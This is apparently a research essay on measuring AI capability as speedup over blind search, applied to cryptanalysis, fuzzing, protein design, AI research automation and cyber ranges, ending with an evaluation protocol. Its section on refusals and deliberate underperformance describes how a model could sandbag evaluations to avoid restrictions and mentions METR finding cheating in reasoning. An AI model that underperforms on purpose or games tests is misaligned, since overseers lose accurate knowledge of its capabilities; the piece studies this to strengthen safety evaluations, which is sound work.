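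Ivanov also gives an extreme case of gaming: a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but can still be very capable. Comparing companies is hard too. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Even a shared sample would favour models whose training data resembled it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured benchmark results instead of loss for this reason. But Ivanov's main finding changed little whether the models were tested on web text, code or miscellaneous data.

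### From perplexity to search cost

Loss can also be compared with a blind baseline. A model that guessed uniformly among 200,000 tokens would need 17.6 bits per token. If OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms per token, a loss of 0.76 is 1.1 bits, about 16.5 fewer than blind guessing. GPT-4 already needed about 16.3 fewer bits per token.

That small difference adds up over a long text. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 saves 0.22 bits per token, or 65 bits for the 300-token program in the earlier calculation, if that program is typical of the test text. Writing that exact program would then take 2^65 times fewer samples on average.

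As in that calculation, this speedup isn't for finding any program that works. Loss is also an average over many texts, so two models with the same loss can speed up search very differently. Suppose a new model saves 3 bits per program on average. It may find every program 8 times faster, or it may find one program in ten a billion times faster and the others no faster. The second case could be far more valuable for discovery.

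Reasoning further weakens the link between pretraining loss and search speedup. Suppose a model that answers immediately solves a task with probability 2^−40. If it writes out its reasoning first, one attempt in 100 finds the right idea, after which the model succeeds half the time. Its overall chance is 0.5 percent, so it needs 200 attempts instead of about a trillion, a gain of 32 bits. Even if each attempt takes 100 times as many tokens, the gain is still about 26 bits. The pretraining loss is the same in both cases, because it measures how well the model predicts existing text. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower perplexity.

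Tools and feedback change the search in the same way. A model can write a program that tests a million objects, or learn something from an evaluator's feedback that it couldn't have learned from any amount of pretraining. The relevant probability is the chance of success given everything the system has seen and done so far, which a test on fixed text doesn't measure.

The history of the two measures fits this account. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but benchmark indexes didn't show a matching acceleration. One hypothesis, from a METR research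 note reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which is the part of the search that perplexity leaves out.

### Falling prices

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or 3.7 bits. If a researcher keeps an old dollar estimate for blind search but measures the system at current prices, the speedup could therefore grow by several bits a year even if the system tests the same number of candidates.

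Pricing both searches on the same date removes part of this drift, because cheaper processors also make blind search cheaper. But the cost of reaching a score can also fall because models need fewer tokens, which is a real improvement in search, or because companies run the same model more cheaply and charge less. A speedup in dollars combines both effects. Reporting the number of candidates and the computing time as well helps to separate them.

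The expenditure horizon mostly measures how far an agent can get, so it can barely change even when prices fall sharply. If everything GPT-5.5 used became 13 times cheaper, its gain of 0.94 percent would cost about $720 instead of $9,400. People would still need $2,350 to match it. The horizon would rise only from $2,300 to $2,350, because the agent had already stopped finding improvements. But a company that wanted a 0.9 percent gain would now pay several times less for the agent than for people, a difference that the ratio of costs measures.

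### Beyond human level

| Measure | Baseline | Unit | What researchers must know | When systems pass human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup over blind search | Blind search | Ratio or bits | The search space, the density of solutions and the system's cost | Still defined, but harder to estimate as solutions get rarer |
| Expenditure horizon | People with the same budget | Dollars | Progress at each budget, for people and for the agent | Undefined if the agent is better at every budget |
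| Time horizon | Time people take | Hours | Human times and the system's success rates on many tasks | Human times become guesses, then stop existing |
| Perplexity | None needed; uniform guessing is implied | Loss per token | The model's predictions on text it has not seen | Still defined, but text has a limit to how predictable it is |
| Cost of a given score | The same score at an earlier date | Dollars | Prices and benchmark results | Still defined, but says nothing about higher scores |

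METR acknowledges that an agent will have no expenditure horizon once its returns no longer fall faster than people's. The time horizon will become harder to measure more gradually. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold each year, so a horizon of 40 hours in late 2026 would become 400 hours in late 2027 and 4,000 hours, or two working years, in late 2028. Few organisations could pay enough people to do enough tasks of that length. METR's latest update already uses estimates of the human time for some tasks. Problems that people have tried and failed to solve, such as the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, have no human time to measure.

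AI has not passed people at every kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. AI is passing human baselines first on problems with automatic evaluators, which are the problems program search is used on.

A blind-search baseline still applies to tasks that no person can solve, because the chance that a random program passes a test doesn't depend on what people can do. But the baseline can be defined and still be unknown in practice, as it is for the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers can still compare two systems on the same task, because the baseline cancels when they divide one system's speedup by the other's.

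But this independence makes the number hard to interpret. Most people can picture a week of an expert's work or $2,500 of labour. A speedup of 50 bits means little unless the reader knows the search space, and it doesn't show whether the task would be trivial or impossible for a person. Adding a human result helps where one exists, since the system's lead over the person doesn't depend on how long blind search would take.

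When tasks are too hard for people to solve, an earlier AI system can serve as the baseline instead. For example, the earlier system might be 2 bits ahead of people on tasks they can solve, and a newer system 3 bits ahead of the earlier one on harder tasks. The newer system is then 5 bits ahead of people only if the 2-bit gap would also hold on the harder tasks, which nobody can check because people can't solve them.

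## Could the measure track dangerous capability gains?

Cryptographers already measure security in bits of search, where a scheme has n bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. They try to design schemes that nobody can break much faster than by trying every key. When someone finds a better attack, the drop in strength is the speedup in bits. Cryptography is therefore a good place to start asking whether this kind of measure could warn of dangerous AI capabilities. Software security, protein design and AI research have rougher baselines.

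### Attacks on ciphers

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys, which effectively halves their strength. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a speedup of 2^26, or about 67 million. If each step took a billionth of a second, the attack would take under five minutes instead of 585 years.

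Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, and the researcher in charge, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, mostly helped them organise their work. One copy rejected the key idea too early, but another worked out how to use it. People had already narrowed the search by proving that a certain hidden symmetry would make HAWK vulnerable to attack, though nobody knew whether such a symmetry could be found.

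The 26 bits measure how much faster the new attack is than the old one, not how quickly Claude found it. We can't estimate how long a blind search would have taken to find the attack, because nobody can say what fraction of all possible lines of research would have led to one that works. The best available comparison is with the reviewers who missed the attack, but nobody recorded how many hours they spent.

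Anthropic describes other attacks from the same project. AES is the most widely used cipher for scrambling data with a shared key, and LEA is a cipher for small devices. Both scramble a message in repeated rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds.

| Target | Improvement | Bits saved | Can anyone run the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | From 2^64 to 2^38 steps | 26 | Yes |
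| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster | 7.6 to 9.6 | No, it needs about 2^105 chosen messages |
| LEA with 13 of its 24 rounds | From 2^98 pairs of messages to under 2^30 messages | At least 68, in data | Yes, in under an hour on a desktop computer |

None of these attacks threatens a system in use. HAWK was a candidate, and the attacks do not break the full versions of AES or LEA. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) judged the HAWK and AES results very different in quality, although Anthropic announced them together and each cost about the same to find.

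Single successes also don't show how often a model succeeds. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks from Anthropic and several universities, gives a better idea. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models each broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes and six to twelve of the full-strength schemes in a harder group. If researchers recorded the cost of every attempt, a benchmark like this could measure each new attack's speedup over the best published one and the cost of finding it.

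### Flaws in software

The closest thing to blind search in software security is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Most modern fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches and keep altering the inputs that reach new parts, so their search is not blind.

The measured speedup can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a flaw is reachable only if four bytes of the input have particular values. Random inputs match all four about once in 4.3 billion tries, or about five days at 10,000 tries a second. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, a fuzzer that detects each correct byte needs only about 1,000 tries. A language model that reads the code may find the four values and need only one try. Its speedup would then be about 32 bits over random inputs but only about 10 bits over the better fuzzer.

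Google made one of the first direct comparisons between an AI agent and fuzzing. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) describes a flaw that Big Sleep, an agent from Google's Project Zero and DeepMind teams, found in SQLite, a very widely used database program. The teams then fuzzed SQLite for 150 hours of processor time without finding the same flaw.

The rule for runs without a success implies that the fuzzer would probably need more than 50 processor hours on average. At a few cents an hour, that costs a few dollars, and the agent's search may well have cost more. So the comparison shows that the agent found something a fuzzer could easily miss, but not that the agent was cheaper. Google's team had also pointed the agent at recent changes to the code, which narrowed the search before it began.

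A more useful test would run a fuzzer and a model on the same programs with the same budget and count the distinct flaws each one finds that a person confirms. The results would have to include programs where the model found nothing, because a company that publishes only its successes makes the cost per flaw look lower than it is.

### Protein design

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins. UA.News reported that about 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests.

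In at least one case, biologists have measured how rare such proteins are among random ones. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, searched about 6 trillion random proteins for any that bound to ATP, a small molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated that about one in 100 billion did. Compared with that rate, a hit rate of 11 percent is a speedup of about 11 billion times, or 33 bits.

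The two numbers come from different tasks, since OpenAI's models designed proteins for other targets. An easier target or a looser standard for binding would raise both rates. Specialised biology models also helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result can't be credited to the general model alone. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reached a hit rate of about 19 percent on its own targets in 2023.

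Whether search is measured in candidates, time or money matters even more here than in software. Keefe and Szostak tested their trillions of proteins together in a test tube, and by their estimate about 60 of them would have bound to ATP. A laboratory that tests 100 designs one by one at a hit rate of 11 percent gets 11 hits. Each design is billions of times more likely to work, but the laboratory may not save much time or money. Design is most valuable when no mass test exists, or when a protein has to do several things at once.

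### AI research

Speeding up the search for better training algorithms is a special case because a better algorithm produces a stronger AI system, which may find the next algorithm sooner.

Progress accelerates if search speeds up faster than good ideas get rarer. Suppose each improvement doubles the efficiency of training, the resulting system searches s times as fast as the last one, and the next doubling is d times as hard to find. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the one before. If s is 2, d is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, and infinitely many doublings would take 48 months in total. If s is 1.5 and d is 2, the first three take 12, 16 and about 21 months, so progress slows. Measured in bits, progress accelerates when the speedup each new system gains (log₂ s) is greater than the added rarity of the next improvement (log₂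 d).

The endless series is only an illustration, because training can't become infinitely efficient and testing an idea takes computing time no matter how quickly a system proposes it. But *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that many years of progress at the present rate would take only months.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how far its own research has gone in this direction. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated the share of research tasks that its agents completed without human help:

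| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and October, the rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

The doubled success rate in the first row would be a gain of one bit if each task were a new draw with the same chance of success. But an agent that fails a task may fail it every time, in which case running it twice doesn't help. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures don't isolate the change in capability.

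An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), shows that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. Agents still needed a lot of direction on long tasks, and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck, with computing power as another limit.

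### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include research automation in their safety frameworks, which define the capabilities that require stronger precautions, but each measures it differently. Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the speed of its research. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, one way to reach the highest level is to sustain, for several months, a pace at which a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a level for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost.

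| Company | What it compares | Ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pace of research with and without AI | 2, or 1 bit |
| OpenAI | Calendar time for the same progress | 5, or 2.3 bits |
| Google DeepMind | Cost of the same work by people and by AI | 1, or 0 bits |

None of these is a speedup in search, and a search speedup doesn't convert into any of them at a fixed rate. Suppose finding ideas takes 20 percent of a research project and testing them takes 80 percent. A system that finds ideas 1,000 times faster, a gain of 10 bits, shortens the project by only 20 percent, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. If finding ideas took 95 percent of the project, the same 10 bits would make research almost 20 times as fast.

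Anthropic's experience shows how hard even the simpler ratio is to measure. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a value above 2 plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

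METR also made its own assessment over 11 weeks. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. In bits, the range is 0.1 to 1.5, which includes the threshold of 1. Outsiders can't do much to narrow it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

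A search speedup on a fixed set of research problems would be easier to reproduce than a company's estimate of its overall pace of research, because outsiders could run the same problems. It could also change before the pace of research does. But it would cover only research that can be scored automatically, so the company would still need its overall estimate.

### Equal speedups at different prices

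Whether a capability is dangerous depends on who can afford to use it, and a speedup ratio doesn't show that. Two systems could each carry out a different harmful task at a millionth of the cost of blind search, a speedup of about 20 bits, but one task would still cost far more than the other if its blind search cost far more.

| | Blind cost | Speedup | Cost with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $100 million | 1 million | $100 |
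| System B | $10 trillion | 1 million | $10 million |

Almost anyone can afford the first task, but only governments and large companies can afford the second. Ciphers are a more extreme example. Nobody could run an attack that cut a key's strength from 256 to 128 bits, even though it would be a speedup of 128 bits, five times as many bits as for HAWK-256.

The obvious remedy is to publish the cost as well. Logarithms then become useful again, because they show how far a system is from a dangerous price. If evaluators set an alarm at $1,000, system B is 13.3 bits away. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If system B's cost fell at that rate, it would reach $1,000 in about 3.6 years. This projection is rough at best, because new models often bring sudden drops, but it is more informative than the original 20 bits.

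A model reaches OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber capability if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. The threshold sets no limit on cost, so a model that could do this for $100 and one that needed $100 million would both qualify. Leaving cost out is defensible as a precaution, because the price will probably fall, but the $100 model calls for a much more urgent response.

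Access also matters, because a company can refuse dangerous requests to a model on its own servers but not to a copy that someone has downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, and later found a smaller gap. It cautioned that this may not hold for the larger jumps that followed. An alarm based on the price of a leading model therefore gives some time to prepare, but perhaps less than a year.

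### From never solved to always solved

Until a system succeeds, its failures give only a lower limit on the effort it needs to succeed. AISI had this problem with Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security firm, without deliberately adding a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, and the two Astra models then succeeded in every run they completed.

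Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the numbers:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The measure works well for comparing the last two models. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 1.4 bits ahead of its predecessor in money and 1.5 bits ahead in time. The measure can't quantify the most important step, from failure to success, because the ratio there has no upper limit. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

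The result is a limited guide to real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

An evaluation can give earlier warning if it measures partial progress. AISI's older range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps, so anyone tracking this average could see that a full success was close.

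A simple model shows why success can arrive suddenly. Suppose a task has 32 consecutive steps, each with the same chance of failure, and the first failure ends the attempt.

| Failure rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 1% | 27.2 | 72% |

Halving the failure rate per step twice, from 20 to 5 percent, turns a task that looks impossible into one that a few attempts will solve. The average number of steps completed rises much more evenly. The model fits AISI's results only roughly. Given its average of 16 steps, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of ten attempts, with about a 9 percent chance of finishing none. Some steps are probably much harder than others, and an AI can get stuck at the same one every time.

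Counting steps is also harder in a test like Zero Energy, where attackers have to find a route that nobody planned. One alternative is a series of separate tasks of increasing difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on one such series, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
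| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The results show a clear improvement below the highest level, but they would be a poor basis for predicting when a model will first solve an Elite task. Both models did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, so the levels don't match what is difficult for AI. AISI calls its own cyber time horizons inexact predictors for a similar reason.

Evaluators could set the levels by search effort instead. In cryptography they can do this exactly, by starting with shorter keys or fewer rounds of the same cipher and measuring how the computation needed for an attack grows as they increase either one. Elsewhere they would have to rank tasks by how often earlier models solved them. Even then, a new idea can skip several levels at once, as happened with HAWK.

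### Harms without a quick test

Searching quickly requires a quick way to tell whether a candidate works. Claude's two main results in cryptography differ greatly in how easily people can check them. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers the key. Because the AES attack can't be run, people had to check the reasoning behind it. Anthropic reports that Claude found it in one week and that two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

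Many harmful plans are more like the AES attack. A campaign to manipulate public opinion has no test that returns a score in seconds, and a real trial may alert the people who would stop it. Other plans depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. If a project needs $1 million of computing and $1 million of physical work, making the computing 1,000 times cheaper only cuts the total by about half. Measuring the speedup on the computing alone would give a gain of about 10 bits, while the gain for the whole project is about 1 bit.

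This objection is right about what the measure can cover, but a speedup can still matter for physical work, because evaluators can count physical trials instead of computer-generated candidates. If a model raises the share of designs that work from 1 in 900 to 1 in 9, the laboratory needs 100 times fewer tests, a gain of 6.6 bits in the step that was limiting progress. For harms with no automatic test, a controlled trial comparing people with and without the model's help is better, though slower and more expensive.

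Slow testing can also delay defenders more than attackers. An attacker may accept a plan that works one time in ten, while a defender repairing a system has to be confident that the repair doesn't break anything else. Attackers can therefore sometimes act on candidates that a careful researcher would still be checking.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

An evaluation measures what a model does, which can be much less than it is able to do. For example, Claude at first would not attempt the AES attack. It wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most studied cipher of its kind. A researcher told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and soon found some that helped attack six rounds of AES.

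The researcher then asked for an attack on seven rounds. Claude found the main idea over the next three days, needing only three more substantive messages, all of which told it to keep going or aim higher. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded no success at any budget, even though the same model succeeded for about $100,000 when given a few sentences of encouragement.

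Claude seems to have misjudged what it could do. A model could also fail on purpose, for example because it inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions. Suppose it can solve a task half the time but deliberately succeeds in only 1 of 100 runs. Its measured speedup falls by a factor of 50, or 5.6 bits. If it deliberately fails every run, its measured speedup disappears.

Low scores are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though high scores are still strong evidence of capability. If a blind search would need a trillion tries and a model succeeds within ten, the result is almost certainly not luck, so evaluators need only rule out memorized answers and flaws in the test. To hide its ability, a model would also have to fail in every run and under every prompt, because one clear success would reveal it.

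Evaluators can make it harder for models to hide their capabilities by reading the models' written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also exposed many cases of cheating. METR also used OpenAI's answers to a checklist to increase its confidence that the results weren't misleading. Reviewing reasoning works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is really doing, and METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

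### A workable protocol

A warning system doesn't need an exact blind cost, which cancels when evaluators compare two models on the same task. The following procedure puts the rest of these points into practice:

1. Choose private tasks that resemble the harmful capability but are safe to solve, such as weakened ciphers and simulated networks. Fix the test for success before any model sees them.
2. Include easier versions of each task, and record partial progress.
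3. Run a conventional tool, such as a fuzzer or the best published attack, and at least one earlier model on the same tasks.
4. Test each new model with its safeguards off. Use several prompts and search procedures, let experts try to improve them, and keep the best.
5. Record the cost of every run, including failures, in money and in time.
6. Have people check every success for flaws in the test, and have people and AI systems search the failures for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance.
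7. Publish the cost per success, the model's lead in bits over the earlier model and the conventional tool, and its distance in bits from an alarm price set in advance.
8. Repeat the tests when a new model, a better search procedure or a large price cut appears.

The alarm price determines how much testing is necessary. By the same rule as for the fuzzer, evaluators who want to show with 95 percent confidence that a success costs more than $10,000 have to spend about $30,000 on a model's attempts without seeing one succeed. For an alarm price of $1 million, they would have to spend $3 million on each task. The result still wouldn't show what the model might achieve with a better prompt.

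Detecting a dangerous capability can be far cheaper. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000, and twelve successes in a row show with 95 percent confidence that the model succeeds at least 78 percent of the time under those conditions. If the alarm price were $10,000, GPT-6.2 Astra would be past it by almost 6 bits and GPT-6 Astra by 4.5 bits.

Evaluators can't afford to rule out success at every price an attacker might pay, so they need to raise the alarm early. They could sensibly act when a model's cost per success comes within a few bits of the alarm price, when its partial progress rises sharply, or when tests can no longer show that it is far from that price. OpenAI applied a rule like the third to Astra in August 2026, adding restrictions because its early tests could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability.

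In the week after those restrictions began, the computing power OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. According to OpenAI, about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. An alarm that covers a single model can therefore shift research to other models, so evaluators should test those too.
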